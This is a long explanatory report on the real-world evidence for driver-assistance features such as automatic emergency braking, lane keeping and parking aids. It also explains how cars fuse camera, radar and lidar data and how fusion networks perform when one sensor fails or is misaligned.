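The best-known figures come from Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, who used police reports from 2009 to 2015 and vehicle data from six manufacturers that sold lane-departure warning as an option. According to IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017), cars with the warning had 11% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes than cars without it, and 21% fewer such crashes with injuries. If every car had been equipped with the warning and it had worked equally well in all of them, the United States would have had nearly 85,000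 fewer police-reported crashes in 2015.

Without the adjustments for the driver, the reductions were 18% and 24%, and the fatal crash rate was 86% lower. There were too few fatal crashes for IIHS to adjust the 86% figure, so it is poor evidence of how many lives the warning saves.

Cicchino applied the same method to blind-spot warning and found 14% fewer lane-change crashes and 23% fewer lane-change crashes with injuries. Only the 14% reduction was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. The analysis of injury crashes estimated a reduction for five of the six manufacturers it included, so a benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

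Other researchers had found much larger effects for lane-departure warning. IIHS cites a 2015 study of American truck fleets, in which the warning cut relevant crashes by nearly half, and a study of Volvo cars in Sweden, in which relevant injury crashes fell by 53%. Cicchino estimated that the IIHS results would be in line with these if drivers had left the warning on all the time. In a survey that IIHS published the same summer, *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, drivers had switched off their lane systems nearly half the time. Correcting for that would raise the 21% reduction in injury crashes to about 40%, which is fairly close to the Swedish figure and makes her estimate plausible for injuries. The 11% reduction in all relevant crashes would rise to a little over 20%, only about half the effect in the trucks. Some of that gap may exist because fleet operators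 can require their drivers to leave a warning on and truck drivers spend long hours on motorways.

### The PARTS studies

PARTS had far more data. Its January 2025 study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023. It identified 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes, 2.1 million of them in crashes relevant to the features. In November, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to examine injuries. The table gives the November estimates of how much each feature reduced the crashes it is meant to prevent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no benefit.

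| Feature | Relevant crash | Any severity | Moderate injury or worse | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane-departure warning alone | Leaving the road, no other vehicle involved | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
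| Warning and lane keeping | Same | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Same | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

AEB has the clearest record of reducing crashes. It prevented about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead, and in the January study that share rose from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. The effect on serious and fatal crashes was smaller, perhaps because many of them involve high speeds or impaired drivers.

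MITRE, the non-profit that runs PARTS, publicised a reduction of nearly 60% in rear-end injury crashes. The exact figure is 58.5%, and it covers only crashes with moderate or worse injuries in 2021–2023 models. The reduction includes crashes that still happened but caused less serious injuries, because PARTS can't distinguish these from crashes that AEB prevented. The figure for 2015–2017 models was 49.1%, and PARTS describes the difference as statistically significant in one part of its report but not in another.

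The choice of control crash could make AEB look slightly more effective than it is. If cars with AEB brake harder, other drivers may hit them from behind more often, which would increase the control count and make the relevant crashes look relatively rarer. But the error would have to be very large to matter. If cars with AEB were struck 5% more often for this reason, a measured reduction of 49% would correspond to a true one of about 47%.

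Factors other than sensors also affect how well AEB works. PARTS found in January that AEB's effectiveness fell by about 4% for every extra 1,000 pounds (450 kg) of vehicle weight, and suggests that heavier vehicles' longer braking distances may be responsible. AEB was also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle or a bus, possibly because it had trouble detecting them, although PARTS had few such crashes to study.

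The pedestrian result is much weaker. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, an earlier PARTS analysis by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, found no detectable effect in data on 47 million vehicles. One reason the estimate is low may be that PARTS also counted crashes with cyclists and scooter riders, whom not every version of pedestrian AEB can detect. PARTS also names poor lighting, dark clothing and speeding as subjects for further research.

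For lane-departure warning alone, the IIHS estimate of 11% lies well outside the confidence interval around the PARTS estimate of 2%. IIHS included sideswipes and head-on collisions, which PARTS left out because police reports didn't show which vehicle had left its lane. IIHS also studied cars whose warning was an optional extra, and people who pay for a safety option may drive more carefully in ways that age, sex and insurance risk don't capture.

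For crashes in which a single car leaves the road, the PARTS figure deserves more weight because it is based on far more data. But PARTS warns that its control crash is less suitable here, since cars tend to leave the road in rural areas with high speed limits, where rear-end collisions are less common.

### Why lane features prevent so few crashes

Researchers had expected more from lane-departure warning and prevention, which could address as many as 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). PARTS suggests that drivers may be switching the features off, which is a good explanation for older cars but a weaker one for newer cars. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, checked the settings on more than 2,000 cars of model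 years 2017 to 2023 that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, DC, and found the lane systems on in almost nine in ten.

If nine in ten drivers leave lane keeping on, the drivers who switch it off can explain only a small part of the shortfall. A 5.3% reduction across all equipped cars would mean about 5.9% in cars with it on. PARTS also found no significant improvement in lane features between 2015–2019 and 2020–2023 models, even though owners were apparently using them more. The dealership check covered one region and only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so usage elsewhere may be lower.

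The driver's condition is probably more important. IIHS examined 631 crashes in which a car had drifted from its lane and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated, often because they were asleep or ill. A warning might wake someone who is dozing, but it can't help a driver who has lost consciousness. If none of these drivers could respond, a warning that detected every drift would prevent at most 66% of such crashes. If half of all drivers also switched the warning off, as in the 2017 survey, it would prevent at most about a third.

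Steering assistance doesn't fully solve this problem. Lane keeping briefly steers the car back towards its lane, and lane centring steers continuously, but both leave the driver responsible. A car whose driver is unconscious may drift again after the correction.

The difference between warning and acting is larger for braking. Aukema and colleagues estimated that forward collision warning alone cut front-to-rear crashes by 16%, while warning combined with AEB cut them by 49%. For road departures, they found no significant benefit from a warning alone and an 8% reduction when the car also had lane keeping. Cars that only warn may be older or have simpler sensors, which could explain part of the difference. But the reduction in rear-end crashes was about three times as large with AEB, which suggests that much of the benefit depends on what the car does after detecting a hazard.

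Lane features may also have no effect on many road departures. A car can skid off a wet bend while its driver is awake and trying to steer. Lane features need visible markings and typically don't operate at low speeds, and the police reports PARTS used had no information about the markings. Counting crashes that no lane system could have prevented lowers the estimated benefit, even if the feature works well when a driver drifts across a clear line.

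### What insurance claims add

In HLDI's 2012 results, forward collision systems and headlights that turn with the steering reduced claims, while blind-spot and parking aids had no clear effect (Insurance Journal, 2012). Lane-departure warning appeared to increase claims, for reasons HLDI couldn't explain.

Later claims data are more favourable to blind-spot warning. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) analysed more than 11 million insured vehicle years. Mazdas with blind-spot warning and rear cross-traffic alert, which detects vehicles approaching from the side as the car reverses, had 4% fewer claims for damage to the insured car and 13% fewer for injuries to other people. Claims for damage to other people's property fell by almost 10%, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). The two features share radars in the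 rear bumper and are fitted together, so HLDI couldn't estimate their effects separately.

Mazdas with a head-up display, which projects speed and alerts onto the windscreen but detects nothing outside the car, also had 3% to 9% fewer claims, depending on the type of insurance. HLDI suggests that the display helps drivers by letting them look away from the road less often. But expensive options may also attract a different kind of owner. If that explains some of the display's apparent benefit, it may also explain some of the blind-spot result.

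Claims data show little benefit from lane features. Mazda sold its front-facing features in packages, since many of them share a forward camera. HLDI compared cars with six increasingly complete packages to cars with none of the features. Claims for damage to other people's property were 13%, 16%, 19%, 30%, 23% and 39% lower, from the simplest package to the fullest. Adding lane-departure prevention, which steers as well as warns, increased the reduction from 16% to 19%.

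The feature may not have caused even that modest step, because cars with the fuller packages were generally newer. The figure fell from 30% to 23% when an alert for tired drivers was added, but the alert is unlikely to have caused more crashes, so differences between packages must also reflect chance and other changes to the cars. The last and largest step came with automatic braking in reverse, a parking feature that uses ultrasonic sensors and prevents many of the minor car-park collisions that dominate insurance claims.

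Consumer Reports described a study of BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017 in which cars with forward collision warning, lane-departure warning and AEB had 5% fewer claims for damage to the insured car and 16% fewer for injuries to others. Adding lane-keeping assistance brought no further reduction. CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI Research Sees Little Benefit from Partial Automation in Preventing Crashes* (2024) reported little evidence in crash records or insurance data that partial automation had a benefit beyond that of features such as AEB.

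Insurance claims are a poor way to detect the benefit of lane features. Drifting across a centre line can kill someone, but such crashes are much rarer than scrapes in car parks. If 3% of claims came from lane drifting and a feature prevented a third of those, total claims would fall by only 1%, which researchers could easily miss. Claims data therefore support the conclusion that lane keeping saves insurers little money, but they are much weaker evidence about its effect on deaths.

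### The driver's part in the results

A person was driving in all these studies. The driver and AEB work like two sensors under the either-may-trigger rule, since either can brake and a crash happens only if both fail. The 49% reduction therefore measures how AEB performed in situations the driver had already failed to handle.

Suppose drivers meet a million situations that require braking and crash in 100 of them. AEB would reduce those 100 crashes to about 51. The other 999,900 situations don't appear in crash records, because the driver braked in time whether or not the sensors detected the hazard. A car whose sensors missed one in ten of those hazards would have the same crash record as one whose sensors missed none.

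The 51 remaining crashes don't give the sensors' miss rate either. In some, AEB may have detected the vehicle ahead too late to stop, braked on an icy road, or been switched off by the driver. PARTS had no record of whether a feature was on or acted before the crash.

The driver and AEB may also share weaknesses. PARTS found that AEB prevented a smaller share of crashes in bad weather, when people also see less and need longer to stop. A driver who relies on AEB may brake later than one without it, so the two aren't fully independent even in good conditions.

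These studies also don't isolate the effect of the number of sensors. PARTS pooled cars whose AEB used only a camera with cars whose AEB used both a camera and radar. HLDI's simplest Mazda package likewise included cars with a radar or laser sensor, and some models also had a camera.

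## Does adding a sensor to the same task improve results?

Reversing allows a cleaner comparison, because General Motors (GM) sold some models with a rear camera, with ultrasonic parking sensors, with both, or with both plus automatic braking. The camera and parking sensors also cover much the same area. Kidd and Brethwaite (2014), in *Visibility of children behind 2010-2013 model year passenger vehicles*, measured the area behind 21 vehicles where a driver would be unable to see a small child. According to IIHS's *Preventing driveway tragedies* (2014), cameras reduced that blind zone by about 90% on average, and in the eight vehicles with both aids, parking sensors reduced it by only another two or three percentage points. Any benefit from adding parking sensors to a camera would therefore come mostly from giving the driver a second chance to notice the same obstacle.

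### Backing crashes by equipment

*Real-world effects of rear automatic braking and other backing assistance systems* (Cicchino, 2019) compared police-reported backing crashes per insured vehicle year for GM cars in 23 states. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and GM, which supplied the equipment records, have studied the same features in a series of joint reports. *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) linked records for 10.9 million vehicles to police reports from 14 states. *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2017-2021* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues) repeated the work for newer models. Both reports used the same method and control crash as PARTS. The table gives the reduction in backing crashes compared with cars that had none of the aids.

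| Equipment | Cicchino | Leslie and colleagues, 2013–2020 models | Leslie and colleagues, 2017–2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% (not significant) | 32% | 34% |
| Parking sensors alone | 28% (not significant) | – | – |
| Camera and parking sensors | 42% | 41% | 49% |
| The same plus cross-traffic alert | – | 59% | 62% |
| The same plus automatic braking | 78% | 83% | 85% |

If the camera and the parking sensors each prevented their share of crashes independently, Cicchino's figures would predict a rate of 0.95 × 0.72 ≈ 0.68, or a 32% reduction for the pair. She measured 42%. IIHS's *Park assist helps drivers avoid backing crashes* (2018) reports that the whole study covered 640 crashes, which is too few to be confident that the ten-point gap reflects a benefit from combining them.

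The Michigan figures vary less. In the first report, cars with a camera and parking sensors had 13% fewer backing crashes than cars with only a camera (0.59 / 0.68 ≈ 0.87). In the second, they had 23% fewer. The reductions in three earlier rounds of the study fall within the same range.

But even this modest benefit depends on the statistical adjustments. In the raw counts for 2013–2020 models, cars with only a camera had 117 backing crashes per 1,000 control crashes, while cars that also had parking sensors had 133. The benefit appeared only after Leslie and colleagues adjusted for the driver, the vehicle, the road and the year. Those adjustments may well be right, but relying on them makes the benefit less certain than one would expect from a dataset this large.

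The value of parking sensors also seems to depend on who is driving. Cicchino (2017), in *Effects of rearview cameras and rear parking sensors on police-reported backing crashes*, found 34% fewer backing crashes in Buick Lucernes with parking sensors, but little difference in Mercedes cars. Averaged over the two makes, drivers aged 70 and over had 38% fewer backing crashes with sensors, and younger drivers had 1% more. Buicks are popular with older people, some of whom find it hard to turn and look behind them, so the difference between the brands could come from their drivers rather than their sensors.

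Cross-traffic alert, the next step in the table, adds coverage because it detects vehicles approaching from the side, which parking sensors can't reach. It cut the remaining crashes by 31% and 25% in the two Michigan reports, more than the parking sensors did. That makes sense, since 71% of the crashes in Cicchino's 2019 study involved backing into a moving vehicle.

### An unexpected object behind the car

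David Kidd and colleagues at IIHS tested the same aids with 111 volunteers in a car park near Los Angeles. The volunteers believed they were evaluating the entertainment system of a Chevrolet Equinox. As each volunteer backed out of a space at the end of the test, the researchers put a foam cutout of a child-size crash-test dummy in the car's path. The cutout stood still for some drivers and moved in from the driver's side for others.

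Every driver without an aid hit the stationary dummy, as did 15 of the 16 drivers with parking sensors alone. Of the drivers with a camera alone, 56% hit it, compared with 75% of those with both aids. Few drivers hit the moving dummy, and neither aid made a statistically significant difference to how many did.

The drivers with both aids clearly did no better than those with only a camera, but it is much less certain that they did worse. With four equipment groups and two versions of the test, there were about 14 drivers per group on average. If the two camera groups had 16 drivers each, like the group with parking sensors alone, 56% and 75% correspond to 9 and 12 collisions. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a 46% probability of a gap at least that wide between two groups with the same underlying risk. The study could also have missed a small benefit from the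 parking sensors.

Parking sensors alone probably did so little because they left drivers too little time to stop. IIHS gives their range as up to 8 feet (2.4 m) at speeds below 5 mph. A car reversing at 5 mph covers that distance in 1.1 seconds, and a driver who isn't expecting an alert can easily take that long to reach the brake. Kidd observed that few of the drivers who braked in response to the alert avoided the dummy.

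In an estimate published by the Mercatus Center, a policy research institute, most of the difference between the two aids also comes from the driver's response. The estimate multiplies the share of crashes a device could address by the device's reliability and the chance that the driver responds in time. The result is 76% × 100% × 55% ≈ 42% for a camera with a 130-degree view and 49% × 70% × 7% ≈ 2.4% for ultrasonic sensors. The camera's advantage is about two to one on the first two factors together and about eight to one on the driver's response.

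One possible reason that adding an alert to a camera brings no further benefit is that the alert changes where drivers look. Kidd and McCartt (2016), in *Differences in glance behavior between drivers using a rearview camera*, recorded drivers' eye movements during four parking manoeuvres. Drivers with a camera, an alert or both looked over their shoulders less than drivers with neither. Those with both spent less of their time looking at the camera display than those with only a camera, and they tended to glance at it just after the alert sounded, as if the sound were a cue to look.

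A driver who waits for the sound before looking at the screen in effect follows the both-must-agree rule. The camera may show the dummy from much farther away, but the driver doesn't look until the parking sensors detect the dummy, when about a second remains. This explanation fits the collision rates, but neither the increase in glances after the alert nor the differences in screen use during the dummy test were statistically significant.

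When the stationary dummy stood in the shade, nearly every driver who looked at the camera display still hit it. Ultrasound works just as well in the shade, so parking sensors ought to back up a camera there, but they would have to give the driver more warning.

The combination looks better in crash records partly because they cover different accidents. In Cicchino's 2019 study, 21% of the crashes involved a parked car, and only 5% of all the crashes caused injuries. Parking sensors may help a driver judge the last metre to a car they know is there, but do little for a driver who doesn't know a child is behind them.

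### When the car brakes for itself

Automatic braking made a larger difference than any extra warning. In the two Michigan reports, cars with rear automatic braking had 59% and 61% fewer backing crashes than cars with cross-traffic alert but no automatic braking. Cicchino estimated a 62% reduction beyond the effect of the camera and parking sensors, after allowing for cross-traffic alert.

Some of this gain could come from the added radar, because GM's rear braking used short-range radar as well as ultrasound, according to IIHS's *Stay within the lines* (2017). But the distances suggest that the braking mattered more. At 5 mph, a car that brakes at a moderate 5 m/s² stops in half a metre, so the 2.4 m range is ample for a computer, although it leaves a person almost no time. The radar may have contributed more at higher reversing speeds.

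GM offered rear automatic braking only on Cadillacs during the period Cicchino studied, so the type of buyer might explain part of her result. Insurance data make this less likely. HLDI compared Cadillacs with and without rear automatic braking, and those with it had 26% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 13% fewer for damage to the insured car. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Study shows rear autobrakes really reduce backing crashes* (2021) reported reductions of 28% and 10% when Subarus were added to the analysis.

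### Forward braking with and without radar

Cameras alone can support good forward braking. Subaru's EyeSight uses two behind the windscreen. When IIHS first tested front crash prevention on a track, at 12 and 25 mph, Subarus with EyeSight avoided the collision at both speeds and ranked highest among 74 vehicles, according to Autoblog's *IIHS introduces new test for avoiding crashes* (2013). The second camera lets the system measure distance but does not protect against glare or darkness, which affect both cameras. A test at such low speeds also could not measure what radar might add on a motorway, at night or in heavy rain.

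Some GM cars had AEB that used only a camera, while others had AEB that used radar, alone or fused with a camera, which allows a comparison on real roads. Leslie and colleagues put the radar and fused systems in one group. The table gives the reduction in crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead. Injury crashes are those with at least a suspected minor injury.

| Feature | 2013–2020 models, all crashes | 2013–2020 models, injury crashes | 2017–2021 models, all crashes | 2017–2021 models, injury crashes |
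|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision alert without AEB | 20% | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| Camera-only AEB | 40% | 55% | 40% | 53% |
| Radar or fused AEB | 45% | 58% | 49% | 57% |

Radar and fused systems did better in every column, by three to nine percentage points, but several differences between the cars could explain part of this advantage.

GM's camera-only system worked only below 50 mph, though a different camera system might not have had that restriction. Leslie and colleagues found no significant evidence that the difference between the systems varied with the road's speed limit, perhaps because most rear-end crashes happen on slower roads.

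GM also sold its combined camera and radar system in a package with adaptive cruise control, which can prevent situations that would require AEB. In an IIHS survey of Dodge and Jeep owners who had used adaptive cruise control, 36% said they followed the car ahead less closely with it on, and only 4% said they followed more closely. Radar could therefore have prevented crashes through adaptive cruise control without improving emergency braking.

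Camera-only AEB cut rear-end crashes by about 47% in saloons, close to the fused system's result, but did worse in larger vehicles. The fused system's results varied less between vehicle types. Leslie and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. Radar may compensate for some difficulty that cameras have in tall vehicles, or the camera system's software may have suited saloons better.

Differences in age and software can distort any comparison across brands. The six-point improvement PARTS found between its oldest and newest models is about as large as the gap between GM's two types of AEB. If a study compared older camera-only cars with newer fused ones, the effect of several years of software development could be mistaken for an effect of the radar. Systems of the same age also vary. IIHS's *Most small SUVs perform well in rear autobrake evaluation* (2024) gave four of eight models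 its top rating for rear braking and one its lowest passing grade, "basic".

The largest recent studies don't resolve the question. The 2025 PARTS study pooled the sensor types. UMTRI's summary of its latest study with GM, which covered 2020–2024 models, gives a single figure for AEB, a 57% reduction in rear-end injury crashes.

### How much of the gain belongs to the extra sensor

The Michigan reports can be used to compare adding a sensor with adding automatic braking in cars from one manufacturer. The table shows how each step changed the number of crashes that remained after the previous step. The last column uses unadjusted counts.

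| Step | What mainly changes | 2013–2020 models | 2017–2021 models | 2013–2020 models, raw counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear camera to camera and parking sensors | Sensor | 13% fewer | 23% fewer | 14% more |
| Camera-only AEB to radar or fused AEB | Sensor | 8% fewer | 15% fewer | 5% fewer |
| Rear cross-traffic alert to automatic braking | Braking | 59% fewer | 61% fewer | 44% fewer |
| Forward collision alert to camera-only AEB | Braking | 25% fewer | 30% fewer | 30% fewer |

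The gains from braking are larger than those from sensors and appear even without adjustment. For parking sensors, the adjustments determine whether the sensors appear to help or hurt. For forward braking, the reduction of 8% to 15% in the remaining crashes is better read as an upper limit on radar's average contribution in these cars than as an estimate of it, because adaptive cruise control and the camera system's speed limit probably account for some of the difference.

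An average can hide a larger benefit in bad conditions, where radar should help most. Suppose a tenth of the crashes that camera-only AEB fails to prevent happen in darkness, glare or heavy rain, and radar would prevent half of that tenth. Adding radar would then reduce those remaining crashes by only 5% overall. Leslie and colleagues checked whether the effect of forward braking varied with other factors in their model, and their starting list included light and weather. Only vehicle type improved the model enough to merit a closer look. This is some evidence against a dramatic advantage for radar at night or in rain, but such crashes are a minority, and the check covered alerts and both kinds of AEB together.

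Crash counts also leave out needless braking, and preventing it may be the main benefit of a second forward sensor. In another IIHS survey, 13% of 183 Toyota owners said their car had braked when there was no risk of a crash. If camera-only cars brake needlessly more often, they will also be hit from behind more often. Those crashes count as control crashes, so the extra ones would hide part of radar's advantage.

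## How does a car combine sensors that disagree?

A second forward sensor can prevent needless braking only if the car's software handles disagreements well. Camera and radar measurements rarely match exactly, even when both sensors work properly, because each sensor has its own errors. Many times a second, the software has to line up the measurements, decide which ones belong to the same object, combine those into one estimate, track the object over time and decide whether to act.

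### Lining up and matching the measurements

Sensors measure at different moments and from different places. To correct for the time difference, the software uses the closing speed to update the older distance measurement. It also converts the sensors' distances to a common reference point, since a radar in the front bumper may sit 2 m closer to the vehicle ahead than a camera behind the windscreen. These corrections work only if the clocks and mounting angles are right, and the angles change with heat and vibration. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) cites drifts of 0.5 to 2 degrees in cars on the road.

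Suppose that, after these corrections, the camera puts a car at 50 m with a standard deviation of 5 m (about two-thirds of its errors are smaller than 5 m), and the radar detects an echo at 46 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If both measured the same car, the gap between their measurements would have a standard deviation of √(5² + 0.5²) ≈ 5.02 m. The actual gap of 4 m is 0.8 standard deviations, within a typical limit of three, so the software treats the two measurements as coming from one object. When there are several cars, it pairs the camera and radar measurements to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

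The camera's error is so large that any radar echo between about 35 m and 65 m would pass this test, so the software also needs to compare direction and speed.

### Combining two estimates

The standard way to combine the distances is inverse-variance weighting, which divides each measurement by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

Fused distance = (50/5² + 46/0.5²) / (1/5² + 1/0.5²) = 186 / 4.04 ≈ 46.04 m

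Fused standard deviation = √(1/4.04) ≈ 0.498 m

The radar gets 99% of the weight because its variance is a hundredth of the camera's, so the combined distance estimate is barely more precise than the radar's alone. The camera is more precise for sideways position. If its standard deviation is 0.3 m and the radar's is 1.5 m, the camera gets 96% of the weight.

The formula gives the best weighted average if the two errors are independent, neither sensor is biased, the standard deviations are correct, and both sensors measured the same object. Applying the formula does not test any of these conditions.

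If the echo at 46 m came from an overpass and the car is really at 50 m, the software still puts the car at 46.04 m, with a standard deviation of about half a metre. The camera's estimate was imprecise but correct, whereas the fused estimate is eight standard deviations from the true position. The fused standard deviation doesn't reveal the conflict, because it depends only on the precision assigned to each sensor, not on how far apart their measurements are.

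The error in speed is more dangerous than the error in distance. A car travelling at 25 m/s closes on an overpass at 25 m/s. If the software assigns that closing speed to a car ahead that is moving at the same speed as its own, it will predict a collision in 1.8 seconds and may brake hard unnecessarily.

A more careful method allows for both explanations. If there is a 20% chance that the echo came from the overpass, the software can give 80% of the weight to the fused estimate and 20% to the camera's estimate alone. The average is then 46.8 m, with a standard deviation of 2.8 m instead of 0.5 m. This probability is hard to choose. If the software sets it too high, it will also discount echoes from real cars.

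### Tracking objects and deciding to act

Tracking an object over time gives the software more evidence. The software usually does this with a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's position and combines the prediction with the next measurement by the same inverse-variance rule. If the filter predicts a distance of 45 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the radar then measures 44.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the new estimate is about 44.7 m.

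Tracking over time can separate the overpass from a moving car. After half a second at 25 m/s, the overpass is 33.5 m away while a car keeping pace is still 50 m away, so the two no longer pass the matching test. If the car ahead has stopped, it and the overpass approach at the same speed, and tracking their motion can't separate them.

The last step is to decide whether the estimate justifies braking. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors do the most harm at this stage. The researchers ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, and in about half of them they corrupted the information that reached the car's control software. Hiding a real vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, inventing a vehicle multiplied them by 2.2, and delaying the information multiplied them by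 1.8.

Misses therefore did more harm than false detections, but the exact figures depend heavily on the junction's layout. When the hidden or invented vehicle was third in the line of crossing traffic, the odds of a collision fell to about a quarter of normal. Every run also had real crossing traffic, whereas most road scenes are harmless, so the voting rules described earlier can still favour caution about braking.

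### Finished objects or shared features

Driver-assistance systems usually combine lists of detected objects. The radar's software produces one list, the camera's software produces another, and a third program matches and merges them. This method, called object-level fusion, suits carmakers because they often buy sensors with built-in software. It also lets engineers test each list separately.

Each sensor's software discards weak evidence before the car can combine it with evidence from other sensors. Suppose each sensor reports an object only when its data are at least ten times as likely with an object there as without one. A pedestrian at dusk might produce a ratio of five in the camera and five in the radar, so neither reports anything. If the sensors' errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 25, and a system that combined the evidence before applying the threshold would detect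 the pedestrian.

Researchers working on driverless cars mostly combine data earlier. Some methods attach image information to individual lidar points, but feature-level fusion is more common. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) describes it step by step. One neural network turns the camera images into features, numbers that describe patterns in the data, and another does the same for the lidar points. The system places both sets of features on a single map of the surroundings viewed from above, called a bird's-eye view, and further network layers find objects in the map.

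Narayanan and colleagues use a map of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide. In every cell, their network estimates one variance for the camera features and another for the lidar features, then combines them using a version of the inverse-variance formula. Each sensor's precision can therefore vary across the map, but the network has to estimate that precision from data that may be faulty.

Feature-level fusion is accurate when both sensors work. Most of the experiments use nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, and report mean average precision (mAP). This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network finds more objects in the right place and reports fewer that aren't there. In a comparison in *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026), the best camera-only network scored 37.0, the best lidar-only network 65.1 and the best fused network 71.1.

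With object-level fusion, a sensor failure leaves the other sensor's list of objects intact. The merging program only needs a signal that the sensor has failed, since an empty list from a failed camera looks the same as one from a working camera with nothing in view. With feature-level fusion, the layers that find objects were trained on maps containing both sensors' features, so losing one sensor gives them a kind of input that never occurred in training.

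### Removing one sensor

Two groups of researchers measured the effect of losing one sensor on networks trained to use two. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, removed all the lidar data or all six camera images from nuScenes recordings. *Boosting Instance Awareness via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026) reports the same kind of test, on recordings from Delft, for networks that combine a camera with a radar that also measures height. The table gives mAP scores, which aren't comparable between the two sets of recordings. The single-sensor rows show separate networks that only ever used one sensor.

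| Network | Second sensor | Both sensors | Camera only | Second sensor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | Lidar | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| SparseFusion | Lidar | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| CMT | Lidar | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MetaBEV | Lidar | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| MoME | Lidar | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |
| Single-sensor networks | Lidar | – | 34.9 | 56.2 |
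| LXL | Radar | 56.4 | 1.8 | 41.7 |
| SGDet3D | Radar | 59.8 | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| SIFormer | Radar | 63.3 | 17.2 | 46.2 |
| Single-sensor networks | Radar | – | 14.2 | 46.3 |

TransFusion, BEVFusion and SparseFusion detected almost nothing without lidar. The cameras could have detected some objects, since a camera-only network scored 34.9, but the fusion software couldn't use them alone. TransFusion takes possible objects from the lidar data and refines them with the images, so without lidar it has nothing to refine. Essl and colleagues repeated the test on BEVFusion and got a similar result, with scores of 1.1 using only the cameras and 56.4 using only lidar.

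Losing the cameras lowered scores much less than losing the lidar. The lidar networks still scored 59 to 64, better than the lidar-only network in the table but slightly below the best lidar-only network in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, which scored 65.1. In *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025) also found that camera faults do less harm than lidar faults, and attribute this to the networks' reliance on lidar. Their own network still scored 68.3 when only the front camera image was missing.

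Partial failures showed the same dependence on lidar. When Park and colleagues narrowed the lidar's view to the 120 degrees ahead, BEVFusion's score fell to 22.0, slightly above the 15.7 of a lidar-only network, even though the cameras still covered all 360 degrees.

CMT, MetaBEV and MoME were designed to handle missing sensors, and all three beat the camera-only network when they lost lidar. SIFormer matched or nearly matched the single-sensor networks whichever sensor failed. A fused network can therefore perform about as well as a single-sensor network after losing a sensor, but only if its designers plan for the loss.

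### Supplying bad data

A sensor that keeps sending wrong data is harder to handle than one that stops sending data. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested how Apollo, a driverless system from the Chinese company Baidu, handles sensor faults. Apollo processes camera and lidar data separately before merging the results, which makes it closer to driver assistance than most research networks are. The researchers simulated each of 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults in 100 traffic scenarios, and counted a violation when a fault made Apollo crash, obstruct traffic, break a traffic rule or fail to reach its destination.

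A misaligned lidar caused an average of 95 violations per 100 scenarios, while a misaligned camera caused fewer than one. The worst camera fault, a broken lens, caused 34, and even the mildest lidar fault caused 51. The inverse-variance example suggests that a misaligned lidar does more harm because its list of objects still appears precise, and the camera's rough distances carry too little weight to correct it.

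The researchers used a search program to find the most harmful version of each fault, so these counts aren't failure rates. They checked some of the results on a real car by covering its camera lens with paper, turning its lidar, or disrupting both sensors at once with a bright light. The car repeated 60% of the selected violations with the lens covered, 82% with the lidar turned and 92% with the bright light.

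Misalignment also harms feature-level fusion. Narayanan and colleagues rotated the cameras by one degree and shifted them 10 cm without moving the lidar. Without alignment correction, their network's nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in size, direction and speed, fell from 73.2 to 67.9. Zhao and colleagues list a lidar-only network at 70.1, so a slightly misaligned camera may be worse than no camera. Adding a component that learns to correct the alignment reduced the loss from 5.3 points to 3.2.

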